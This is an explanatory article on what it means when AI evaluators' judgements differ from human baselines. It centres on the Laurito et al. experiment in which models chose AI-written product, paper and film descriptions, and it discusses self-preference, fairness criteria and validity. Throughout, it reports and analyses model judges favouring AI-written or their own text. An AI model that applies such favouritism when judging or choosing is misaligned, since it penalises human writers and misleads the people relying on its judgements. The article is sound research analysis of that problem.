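# When AI and human judgements of quality differ: bias or better performance?

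## What a difference between model and human judgement can mean

AI evaluators are language models and other machine-learning systems that score, rank or choose between items. Testing companies use them to grade essays, employers use them to sort job applications, and developers of large language models (LLMs) use them to grade the output of other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. People used to do all of this work and still do much of it. The usual way to check an AI evaluator is therefore to collect people's judgements of the same items, called the human baseline, and see where the evaluator's judgements differ.

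When model and human judgements differ, the model often favours one group of items more than people do. The size of that difference is the preference gap, and it can be large. In a test reported in *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human-written ones 88% of the time, compared with 28% for human research assistants.

The sixty-point gap between those figures shows that the model and humans disagree. Laurito and colleagues think bias is the most likely explanation, but they grant in passing that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, and the two percentages don't rule that out. Judging either side right or wrong takes further evidence, and the evidence needed depends on which explanation of the gap is being tested.

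### Five explanations for one gap

The model may be wrong because some feature of machine-written prose, such as its smoothness or length, raises the model's score although the product is no better. One plausible mechanism is predictability. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which model judges tended to give higher scores to text of low perplexity, meaning text whose next words are easy for a model to predict. A model's own prose ought to be very predictable to it.

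When model and human judgements differ, the people may be wrong. A reader who has seen too much AI-written text may rate a product listing lower because of a phrase that has nothing to do with the product. Human raters also skim, tire and defer to authority, and the same review cites work that found gender, authority and style biases in both people and models.

A milder possibility is that people miss details without being prejudiced. Suppose the machine-written listings state the battery life and return terms more often, and buyers who know these things are happier with what they bought. A model that processes every line may detect this difference between listings when a research assistant on the fortieth pair misses it. The model then performs better than people, and the gap between their judgements measures what people missed.

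A person and a model can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may be answering different questions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites experiments in which language models used their own interpretation of a quality such as fluency instead of the definition in the prompt, and conflated qualities that the instructions treated as separate. For example, if a person picks the listing they would trust and a model picks the one with the most information, they can disagree on every pair of listings and both be right.

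The remaining explanation is that the model relies on a prohibited proxy, which can be true even when its choices turn out well. Evaluators rarely observe quality directly, so they use proxies, features that stand in for it. Some proxies are prohibited however well they predict quality. A teacher who grades an essay, for example, should not use the pupil's postcode, even in a town where postcode predicts writing ability. The prohibition may come from the law, a view about fairness or the purpose of the evaluation. If GPT-4 favours machine-written listings because the sellers who use GPT-4 happen to be larger and more reliable firms, its customers may benefit, but a reliable seller who writes her own listings still has reason to complain.

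These explanations can each be partly true, and they require opposite remedies. Developers should move the model towards the human baseline when the model is wrong, but doing so when people are wrong would make the model repeat their mistake on every item it scores.

### Three senses of bias

Part of the trouble is the word "bias". *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses it for any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the paper's example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the make-up of the population. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on what produced the imbalance, which headcounts alone can't establish.

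In the narrowest sense, bias is systematic error against a criterion. A criterion is the measure of true quality that researchers use to check an evaluator, such as a correct answer, a later outcome or a panel's rating. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates systematic distortion from random error, which can distort any one result but balances out on average. An evaluator with inconsistent scores is unreliable, but it is biased in this sense only if its errors tend in one direction.

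People also use "bias" to mean unfair treatment of a group, which need not involve error. The teacher who uses postcodes may be more accurate because of them. A deliberate error can also serve fairness. Danks and London describe developers who train a system for allocating health care on data that show the population as it ought to be. They make the system statistically biased on purpose so that it will not preserve a status quo they think is wrong. Danks and London add that when the law forbids the use of an informative variable, a designer has to choose between two biases, because using the variable breaks the legal standard and ignoring it departs from the statistical one.

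Another possible meaning is unlawful discrimination, for which American employment law recognises two theories. Disparate treatment is intentional; an employer treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. The National Law Review explains that comparing outcomes between groups is a statistical method that can support a claim, not a third theory. Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeal courts are split on whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, or only that chance is an unlikely cause of it. Under disability law, a single applicant who scores badly on a test because of a disability, and loses a job opportunity as a result, may have a claim even if disabled applicants as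 a group score as well as everyone else.

The legal standard can also change when the evaluator does not. In an opinion of 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission interprets and applies them. When it announced the opinion, the Justice Department said the Commission's guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, including its disparate-impact provisions, according to a later article in the National Law Review. The opinion may have changed the legal exposure of firms that use hiring models, but it did not change the models' accuracy.

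A preference for machine-written text is not unlawful discrimination in itself, because Title VII covers discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, not by who or what drafted a text. It could still contribute to a disparate-impact claim if members of one protected group used writing tools less than others did. Whether the preference is unfair is debatable. Measuring a preference gap seems most useful for the empirical question of whether the preference is an error.

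### What the gap measures

It does not answer that question, and the reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let Q be the true quality of an item. Let G be 1 if the item belongs to the group of interest, say machine-written listings, and 0 if it does not. Suppose that

model's score = Q + b_M G + noise

human score = Q + b_H G + noise

Here b_M is the number of points the model adds to an item merely for belonging to the group, and b_H is the number people add. Either may be negative. The noise averages zero within each group.

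Now take averages. Write ΔQ for the real difference in average quality between the group and the other items. The model rates the group higher than the rest by ΔQ + b_M, and people rate it higher by ΔQ + b_H. Subtract one from the other:

preference gap = (ΔQ + b_M) − (ΔQ + b_H) = b_M − b_H

Subtracting the human scores from the model's cancels any real difference in quality, so a researcher will not mistake good work for favouritism. But the result is a single number that depends on two unknowns, the model's bias (b_M) and the human bias (b_H). A gap of 6 points on a 100-point scale could mean that the model adds 6 points and people add none, that the model is impartial and people deduct 6, or that the model adds 9 and people add 3. Collecting more ratings shrinks the margin of error around the 6 but doesn't show which explanation is right. A gap of zero shows only that the two biases are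 equal, as one would expect if developers trained the model to reproduce biased human ratings.

An independent estimate of the quality difference, ΔQ, makes it possible to separate the model's bias, b_M, from the human's, b_H. A researcher can get this estimate from correct answers or later outcomes, then subtract it from each evaluator's preference to obtain each bias.

So far the algebra has assumed that both evaluators score the same quality. If the model scores Q_M and people score Q_H, the same subtraction leaves an extra term:

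preference gap = (ΔQ_M − ΔQ_H) + (b_M − b_H)

Suppose machine-written listings are on average 10 points more complete and 4 points more trustworthy than human-written ones. A faultless judge of completeness and a faultless judge of trustworthiness will differ by 6 points in how much they favour the machine-written listings, though neither is biased. The same kind of gap can appear when a model detects something people overlooked. If that thing is part of the construct, the quality the evaluation is meant to measure, people fell short; otherwise, the model scored something irrelevant. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires deciding what the construct includes.

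b_M may be zero even when an evaluator uses a prohibited proxy. Suppose two groups have average quality of 60 and 50, and an applicant's own file indicates a quality of 58. An evaluator who gives the file and the group average equal weight will score her 59 if she belongs to the stronger group and 54 if she belongs to the weaker one. The scores are correct on average within each group, so b_M is zero, but two applicants with the same file get different scores because they belong to different groups.

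The closest published relative of this model is the regression in *Play Favorites*. Its subject is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, gathered 5,364 answers that nine language models had given to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each answer, and so did the nine models. Leaving out terms for the judge's leniency, the aspect of quality and the model's family, the researchers then fitted

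judge's score = constant + β × (human score) + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0) + error

The slope β measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones, and γ estimates self-preference. γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and clearly negative for the small model Llama 3 8B.

This design is better than most earlier ones. Studies that compared only a judge's scores for its own answers and for those of others could not distinguish favouritism from better answers, and studies that compared raw model and human scores could mistake general leniency for bias. But the regression treats the human score as quality. Substituting the human score from the equations above, and ignoring noise for now, gives γ = b_M − β b_H. If annotators mark down a particular model's style, γ for that model rises even if the judge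 is impartial. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also ran the analysis with scores from a third-party language model in place of the human ones. This is a useful robustness check, but it replaces b_H with the third model's bias, so γ still depends on the bias in the reference scores.

Noise in the human scores causes a separate problem, because the regression then adjusts for only part of any real difference in quality and the rest ends up in γ. If a fraction ρ of the variation in human scores within each group reflects quality, the amount left over is β(1 − ρ)ΔQ. With β at 1, ρ at 0.7 and a real advantage of 10 points, 3 points of real quality would be counted as self-preference. It is hard to estimate ρ for this dataset. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28. Such measures are unreliable when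 most ratings sit at one end of the scale, as they did here, and averaging the three annotators' scores removes some of the noise.

### Three fairness criteria and one table

Many evaluators give a final decision, such as whether to accept or shortlist an entry, rather than a score. Researchers have three main ways to define fairness between groups for such decisions.

- *Selection-rate equality* holds if the evaluator accepts the same share of each group. The usual summary is the selection-rate ratio, one group's acceptance rate divided by that of the group accepted most often.
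- *Separation* holds if, among items of equal true quality, the evaluator accepts each group at the same rate. With only good and bad items, that means the same share of good items and the same share of bad items from each group.
- *Sufficiency* holds if, among items with the same score or decision, each group has the same true quality on average. An acceptance then means the same thing whichever group the item comes from.

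In a hypothetical example, a model accepts 38 of 100 items from group A and 52 of 100 from group B. A later outcome shows which items were good. A human panel has also sorted all 200 items into good and bad. The panel's judgements match the outcome for every item in group A, but not for every item in group B.

| | Group A (outcome and panel agree) | Group B, by outcome | Group B, by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
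| Good items | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Good items the model accepts | 32 (80%) | 48 (80%) | 34 (85%) |
| Bad items the model accepts | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All items the model accepts | 38 | 52 | 52 |
| Share of accepted items that are good | 84% | 92% | 65% |
| Share of rejected items that are good | 13% | 25% | 13% |

With the outcome as the criterion, separation holds exactly, since the model accepts 80% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones in both groups. Sufficiency fails, because an accepted item is good 92% of the time if it comes from B and 84% of the time if it comes from A, and a rejected item from B is also more likely to have been good. The selection rates are 38% for A and 52% for B, a ratio of 0.73, which is under the four-fifths mark that American enforcement agencies have treated as a warning sign. An auditor could accurately report both that this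 model recognises quality equally well in the two groups and that it selects far fewer items from A.

If the panel is the criterion instead, the model accepts 30% of the bad items in B and 10% of those in A, so separation fails. Only 65% of the accepted items from B count as good, against 84% from A, although B's looked better under the previous criterion. The model accepted the same 52 items under both criteria, but these results would naturally be read as showing that it is too lenient on bad items from B.

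The simplest explanation for these figures is that the panel overlooks 20 good items in B and makes no other mistake. In that case, 14 of the 18 accepted items that the panel calls bad are good by the outcome. If the outcome is right, the panel is the evaluator that violates separation, because it finds every good item in A but only two-thirds of those in B.

The preference gap in this example is 14 percentage points, because the model accepts B's items that much more often than A's, while the panel labels equal numbers from each group as good. Measured by the outcome, B's real advantage is 20 points. The model's decisions show only 14 of those points because it makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which narrows the difference between them. The panel's labels show no difference. A researcher with only the model's decisions and the panel's labels would see the 14-point gap but could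 not tell that the model was nearer the truth. Someone with reason to distrust the outcome, perhaps because it consists of ratings by managers who favour group B, could conclude from the same table that the panel was nearer the truth.

### Why unequal groups set the criteria against each other

This model fails sufficiency even though it treats good items alike and bad items alike, whichever group they come from. It fails because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of good items. If the model accepts 80% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones in every group, most of the items it accepts from a group with many good items will be good. In a group with fewer good items and more bad ones, a larger share of the accepted items will be bad.

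Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in an identity that holds for any yes-or-no evaluator. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of accepted items that are good, FPR the share of bad items accepted and FNR the share of good items rejected. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the right-hand side is 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B, it is 1.5 × 0.083 × 0.8, also 10%. The first factor depends only on the base rate and is more than twice as large for B. Equal error rates therefore require a smaller middle factor for B, and because that factor depends only on the PPV, the PPV must differ between the groups. Suppose the designer instead wants 84% of accepted items to be good in both groups, while the model still accepts 80% of B's good items. The model must then accept 22.5% of B's bad items, or 9 instead of 4, so the designer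 would be deliberately adding errors to equalize the PPV.

The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to official records. Because these rates differed so much and the tool was imperfect, a high-risk rating could mean the same probability of reoffending for both races only if the tool's error rates differed between them, which was roughly ProPublica's complaint.

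Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion theorem for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the items scored 70% are good; good items receive the same average score in each group; and bad items also receive the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so a committee of people faces the same limits as an algorithm.

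Psychologists who studied school and employment tests had been here before. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace a version of the conflict to a paper that Richard Darlington published in 1971. Darlington wrote rival definitions of a fair test as rules for how strongly its scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose that group and true quality correlate at 0.2, and that the test is a middling one whose scores correlate with quality at 0.5. The counterpart of sufficiency then requires scores and group to correlate at 0.4. The counterpart of separation requires 0.1, and equal average scores require 0. Another definition, from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, requires 0.2. As the test approaches perfect accuracy, the first, second and last of these converge on 0.2, and only the demand for equal averages stays apart. (The match with separation and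 sufficiency is exact when the variables follow a joint normal distribution.)

Failing a fairness criterion is not by itself evidence that an evaluator is faulty. An evaluator that makes the best possible estimate of each item's quality, from everything that can be known about the item, will satisfy sufficiency but usually violate separation when base rates differ between groups. The violation still matters, because separation concerns who is harmed by mistakes, and accuracy on average does not make up for failing to recognise a good item. Choosing between the two criteria means deciding what evaluators owe to the different people affected.

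In the worked example, the panel's verdict on the model is harsher than it first appears. By the panel's labels, the base rates are equal, with 40 good items in each group, so the theorems allow separation and sufficiency to hold together. The model satisfies neither, and if the panel is right, the theorems can't explain that failure. If the model is judged by the outcome instead, the theorems fully explain why it doesn't satisfy both.

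Selection-rate equality does not take quality into account, so the ratio of 0.73 is the same whichever criterion of quality one accepts. An auditor needs only the decisions and the group labels, which makes the ratio easy to compute and hard to dispute. But an employer could achieve equal rates by choosing carefully among the applicants from A and drawing lots among those from B. Checking separation and sufficiency would reveal this. Separation compares items of equal quality, and sufficiency compares the quality of items with equal scores, so neither can be checked until somebody has said which items are good.

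### Whether the criterion is any good

Thorndike raised this difficulty in 1971. A few years earlier, T. Anne Cleary had given the first formal definition of test bias, under which a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts too low a score for its members on the criterion, the outcome it is meant to predict. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias against black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT tended to predict higher grades for them than they received. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Thorndike objected that such discussions took the criterion to be "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". If professors marked black students down, a test that predicted the grades perfectly would have reproduced the professors' bias and still passed Cleary's check.

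Testing companies partly got around the problem with differential item functioning, a method that looks for bias one question at a time. It tests whether people of the same ability but from different groups are equally likely to answer a question correctly. The best available measure of ability is usually the total score on the same test. The method therefore works well for finding a question that is biased when the others are not, but it can't detect a bias that runs through every question, because that bias also affects the total score.

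Recorded outcomes have faults too, although they can look safer than grades. Chouldechova cautions that the COMPAS data record who was caught rather than who reoffended. At the time, American police were solving 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every base rate and error rate in the dispute is off by an unknown amount.

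*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for such problems to the study of algorithms. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and each inference carries assumptions. One common assumption is that measurement errors are unrelated to group, but this can fail even for height. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more, so an average of self-reports exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation above, this difference in error is a b_H, even though the heights look like plain data.

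Two properties make a measurement usable. Reliability means that measuring again gives much the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, with 26 years of experience, who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness in one year and 96 in the next. Validity is harder, because it asks whether the measurement captures the construct at all, and it comes in degrees. For an essay grade that is supposed to measure writing ability, one would ask:

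- whether the grades look plausible on their face;
- whether they cover all of writing ability, argument as well as spelling, and nothing else;
- whether they agree with other measures of writing that have already proved sound;
- whether they track something they should not, such as family income, more closely than writing ability itself does;
- whether they predict related things, such as success in later written work;
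- whether they bear out what is already known about writing, for instance that practice improves it;
- what happens to pupils and teaching once the grades count.

Agreement with an existing measure is the easiest of these to compute, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that it gives false security when nobody has validated that measure. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

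Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly validated model judges by their correlation with human ratings, which have problems of their own: vague instructions, missing definitions, and little agreement about what expertise a rater needs. Their main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. The human annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5, and "fluency" meant that individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later papers had language models score fluency on the same summaries. One kept this definition but mistakenly used the word for a speech disorder in it, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. The papers also changed the scale, for example to 1–3 or 1–100, and had the models rate summaries singly or in pairs. If a model's scores then differ from the human ones, the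 difference may come from the model, the annotators, or the change in task.

Validation cannot settle every disagreement about a criterion, because people sometimes disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, and they want disputes over its meaning argued openly as disputes about values instead of being settled by the choice of a formula. "Good writing" and "the right person for the job" are contested in a somewhat similar way. In the worked example, the panel and the outcome may differ over 20 items because the panel was careless, or because it valued something that the outcome does not record. In the second case, the count of 60 good items is not automatically more correct than the count of 40. Anyone who uses either count as evidence for or against the model first has to show that it measures what the evaluation was meant to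 measure.

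## Models choosing between products, papers and films described by people or by AI

The 88% and 28% at the start of the previous section come from the 2024 preprint of an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, who published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2025. They borrowed the design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names, such as a Swedish-sounding one and an Arab-sounding one. Laurito and colleagues kept the item the same and varied whether a person or a language model had described it.

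The published experiment used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The existing human descriptions were the sellers' listings, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all now outdated) each wrote an alternative description.

How much the AI description could differ in content from the human one depended on the item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the title, so an AI listing was unlikely to win by containing more facts. For papers, the model received everything except the abstract. It had to roughly match the length of the human abstract, because without that limit its abstracts ran two to three times as long. For films, it received only the title and year and wrote from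 memory. The human and AI summaries of a film could therefore cover different parts of the story, so the film comparison is the least controlled of the three.

The same five models then chose between the descriptions. Each prompt showed one description written by a person and one by an AI, and asked the model to recommend a product from a marketplace, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. The models answered in free text, and the researchers used a second query to identify which item they had picked. The percentages exclude unclear answers, and sometimes there were many. GPT-3.5 gave 44 in 220 product trials.

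For the human baseline, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, chose between the same sorts of pairs without knowing who had written what. They saw only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could say they had no preference. The published article gives these rates for choosing the AI description:

| | People | Models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
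| Papers, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For products with GPT-4's text, the human figure rose by eight points between the preprint and the published version, while the model figure hardly changed. Individual models also varied around the 89% figure. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated each model's rate from the researchers' public files and found that the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

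The human test used only six people. If their individual rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for a matter of taste, the standard error of their average would be about 8 points. The 12-point difference on films might then be chance, but the 53-point difference on products would be much too large to explain that way. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and its findings "not definitive".

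### People as the upper limit

Laurito and colleagues prompted models to choose a product, a paper or a film, not the better piece of writing. They therefore argue that a model which keeps choosing items described by AI is either treating prose style as evidence about the item or acting on a preference for AI prose that it wasn't asked to apply. They presume that both are defects, but allow that further evidence could show otherwise. Their preferred explanation is a halo effect, in which AI prose leads the model to rate the described item more highly.

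The presumption is more or less safe depending on who usually writes the text. A seller can hire a copywriter whether a kettle is good or bad, so fluent copy is weak evidence of the kettle's quality. Researchers mostly write their own abstracts, so a muddled abstract may well be a sign of muddled research. The preprint accordingly concluded more firmly that models were biased when choosing products than when choosing papers. By the same reasoning, a plot summary should be almost worthless as evidence of a film's quality, since the Wikipedia volunteers who wrote it didn't help make the film. Yet people and models differed least over films, and both leaned towards the AI summaries.

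Because the prose might still carry some real information, the researchers infer bias only where models favour AI-described items more often than people do. They reason that any legitimate signal in the writing should sway people too, so they treat the human rate as "a plausible upper limit on genuine quality signals" and count any excess as bias.

In the notation of the previous section, people's preference is ΔQ + b_H, the true difference in quality plus the human bias. That sum is an upper limit on ΔQ only if b_H is zero or positive. Laurito and colleagues had the positive case in mind when they wrote of a possible "AI charisma" that also works on people. If it exists, the rule understates the models' bias. But if people are put off by AI prose, b_H is negative, the sum is less than ΔQ, and the rule counts people's aversion as bias in the models. The limit also fails if models pick up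 real signals that people overlook, a possibility Laurito and colleagues concede in the preprint's aside about "superhuman" shoppers.

The product figures give some reason to suspect that people were biased. Both descriptions in a pair are of the same product, so a judge who considered only the product should pick the AI version about half the time. With GPT-4's texts, the models picked it 39 points more often than that, and people 14 points less often. The writing swayed both groups, in opposite directions, and it swayed the models more. With GPT-3.5's texts, the models were 16 points above half and people 21 points below. By this standard people were more biased with those texts, although measuring the models against people's choices gives the models a 37-point bias.

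An even split is a strict standard, and one can reasonably reject it because products in a real marketplace differ and a sensible shopper might give the writing some weight. But the experiment doesn't establish how often shoppers should choose the product described by GPT-4. The models come closer to the right rate than people do only if that rate is above 62.5%.

Another problem is that forced choices record the direction and steadiness of a preference but not its strength. Suppose people and models have the same slight average preference for AI-written abstracts, but people's choices contain nearly three times as much random variation, from haste, tiredness or individual taste. If the variation follows a normal curve, models will pick the AI abstract 78% of the time and people 61%, which are the published figures for GPT-4's abstracts. About two and a half times as much variation would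 account for the film results. Under the rule, these differences count as bias, even though the underlying preference is identical. Differences in random variation can't explain the product results, because random variation pulls a rate towards 50% and never past it to 36%.

For the same reason, 89% does not measure how much of an advantage AI copy would have in a shop. When two offers are otherwise identical, even a weak preference can decide nearly every choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents shop in a simulated store where products also differed in price and ratings. When another AI rewrote one product's description to sell better, that product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and the rise was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

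### What real shoppers did

So far, the claim that people dislike AI product copy rests on six assistants. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed a far larger test, a randomized experiment on a cross-border retail platform in December 2023. About 4.8 million shoppers took part, in five languages. Half saw the usual human-written product descriptions, and the other half saw the same descriptions with AI-written text above them.

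Sales per shopper were 2.1% higher with the AI text, and the share of shoppers who bought something was 1.3% higher. Buyers also returned 3.9% fewer orders over the following year, and their ratings did not detectably change, so there is little sign that the text raised sales by persuading people to buy things they regretted. Even if shoppers in general shared the assistants' dislike of the AI text, that dislike did not stop them from buying.

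This is some evidence against using the 36% as a limit, but it does not show that the models were right. Nearly half of the products that the platform sells itself originally had little or no descriptive text. In the English-language part of the experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose human description had fewer than 50 words, and not at all for the others, though the difference between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for significance. AI text seems to have helped mainly by supplying information that was missing. In the pairs that Laurito and colleagues used, the human listing already contained the facts that the AI listing drew on. Shoppers on the platform also never had to choose between an AI description and a human one.

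### The letter and the reply

PNAS published a short exchange about the experiment in September 2025. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, called the study rigorous and its central claim compelling, but questioned what it had measured. Nobody told the models who had written the texts, so they might be responding to surface regularities of style rather than to authorship. Some human texts, especially amateur ones, might actually be less polished. And if developers train models to recognise effective communication, a preference for AI prose could reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Yu added that it would then be unclear whether to correct the models or to give more people access to them as writing aids.

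Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) responded to the point about amateurs in *Reply to Yu et al*, noting that sellers often hire professionals to write listings and that academics work hard on their abstracts. Only the film summaries came from volunteers. A large gap in polish is therefore less likely for products, where the models' preference was strongest, though neither side had measured polish.

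Kulveit and colleagues accepted that the models could be described as reacting to a characteristic AI style, and said that "identity" was mostly a useful frame. But they did not think this justified the models' choices, because a shopper who takes style as proof of a better product is still reasoning badly, and human writers still lose out.

Their answer on efficiency was that models and people chose differently, so the models' choices are not aligned with people's, at least insofar as the research assistants' opinions are treated as "the ground truth". They agreed that larger and more varied panels are needed. They also argued that "effective" communication has no clear meaning unless it means effective for human readers. That is a good objection to calling AI prose effective merely because other AIs like it. But an assistant that shops for someone has to buy the right thing, and the test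 of that is whether the buyer ends up better off. Neither the research assistants' preferences nor the models' preferences measure this.

Some of the harm that worries Laurito and colleagues could occur whether the models or people are right about quality. If companies use models to sift pitches, and the models favour AI prose, then people who cannot or will not pay for a good writing model face what the researchers call a "gate tax". They acknowledge that similar divisions could arise even if the models made no faulty inferences.

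### Position effects

Some of the models' choices depended on the order of the items rather than the writing. Llama 3.1 picked the first-listed product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Qwen2.5 picked the second-listed paper about 60% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring the AI text, but the bias can still hide a preference for it. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item in 80% of cases, regardless of the text, and picks the AI text nine times in ten in the rest. Overall it picks the AI text 58% of the time, which looks close to indifference.

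Żatuchin could check this in 27 of the experiment's runs, for which the files record the position of the chosen text. In the median run, the model picked the same slot in both orders for 40% of the items, so position decided those items. In the most extreme runs, GPT-3.5 took the second-listed film summary nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's texts, and Llama took the first-listed product 92% of the time when judging Mixtral's. Leaving out the items that position decided changed a run's result by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most.

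So the reported rates may well understate how often the models prefer AI prose when they do respond to the prose. Position habits pull the models' figures towards 50%, as random variation does to people's. The difference between the two groups therefore partly reflects which group's choices were more affected by things other than the prose. Position habits also change without notice. In the simulated store, Allouah and colleagues found that updating Gemini 2.5 Flash from the preview to the official release switched its favoured position from the bottom row to the top.

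### A shared taste and a taste for oneself

A model that prefers AI prose might be preferring its own. The experiment can separate the two, because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them. Żatuchin arranged the results for each kind of item in a five-by-five table, with one row for each writing model and one column for each choosing model, 21,828 valid choices in all, and fitted

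share choosing the AI text = μ + a_i + b_j + γ × (1 if writer and chooser are the same model, otherwise 0) + error

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is how attractive model i's texts are to every chooser, and b_j is how strongly chooser j favours AI text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium, γ, is the extra share a model gives its own text beyond what the other terms explain.

The premium was small, at 1.3 percentage points on products, −1.0 on papers and 5.4 on films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned the label "own model" among the choosers in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14).

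A conventional regression on the individual choices would have put the pooled premium 3.9 standard errors from zero, which looks overwhelming. Żatuchin argues that this reading is wrong, and the data in the files support him. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge GPT-4's film summaries in three separate runs, it chose the AI summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Having thousands of choices in a table cell doesn't make up for this much variation between runs.

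In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled test would have detected a premium of 5 points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time, so the null result doesn't rule out a smaller premium. The result for films calls for more caution, because the estimated premium was 5.4 points and the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a true premium of 5. Żatuchin also reports a premium of 14.8 points in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answering questions chose between retrieved passages and AI-written ones. But a passage written by the model itself tends to repeat what the model already believes, so it is hard to tell whether the model prefers its own writing or agrees with the content.

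Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the question bears on its business. It is unclear which answer would benefit the firm, since clients could use a single text if all models favour the same writing but would need separate advice for each system if every model favours its own prose. The better safeguard against bias is that the underlying counts are public.

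This analysis doesn't need the human baseline that caused so much trouble above, because it compares models only with one another. If GPT-4 really writes better listings, every chooser picks them more often, and a_i absorbs the rise, so real quality doesn't affect γ. But any taste the models share ends up in μ and a_i along with real quality. If every model gave AI prose an undeserved bonus of 20 points, the table would look the same as if the prose deserved those points. Finding no own-model premium therefore rules out marked favouritism by these models towards their own writing, but leaves open whether their shared preference for AI prose is a mistake.

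Self-preference is easy to remedy by having a different model do the judging. This doesn't work when models share a taste, because a human seller whom one model passes over is likely to be passed over by the next.

Newer models also have similar preferences, at least about which papers to cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies panels of 30 real papers with invented authors and no citation counts. The models could cite at most ten papers from each panel. Their preferences correlated at about 0.65 to 0.71, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. Eight human experts, working on 53 of the same 120 panels, showed no detectable common preference. Using an equal mix of all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess concentration of citations on favoured papers.

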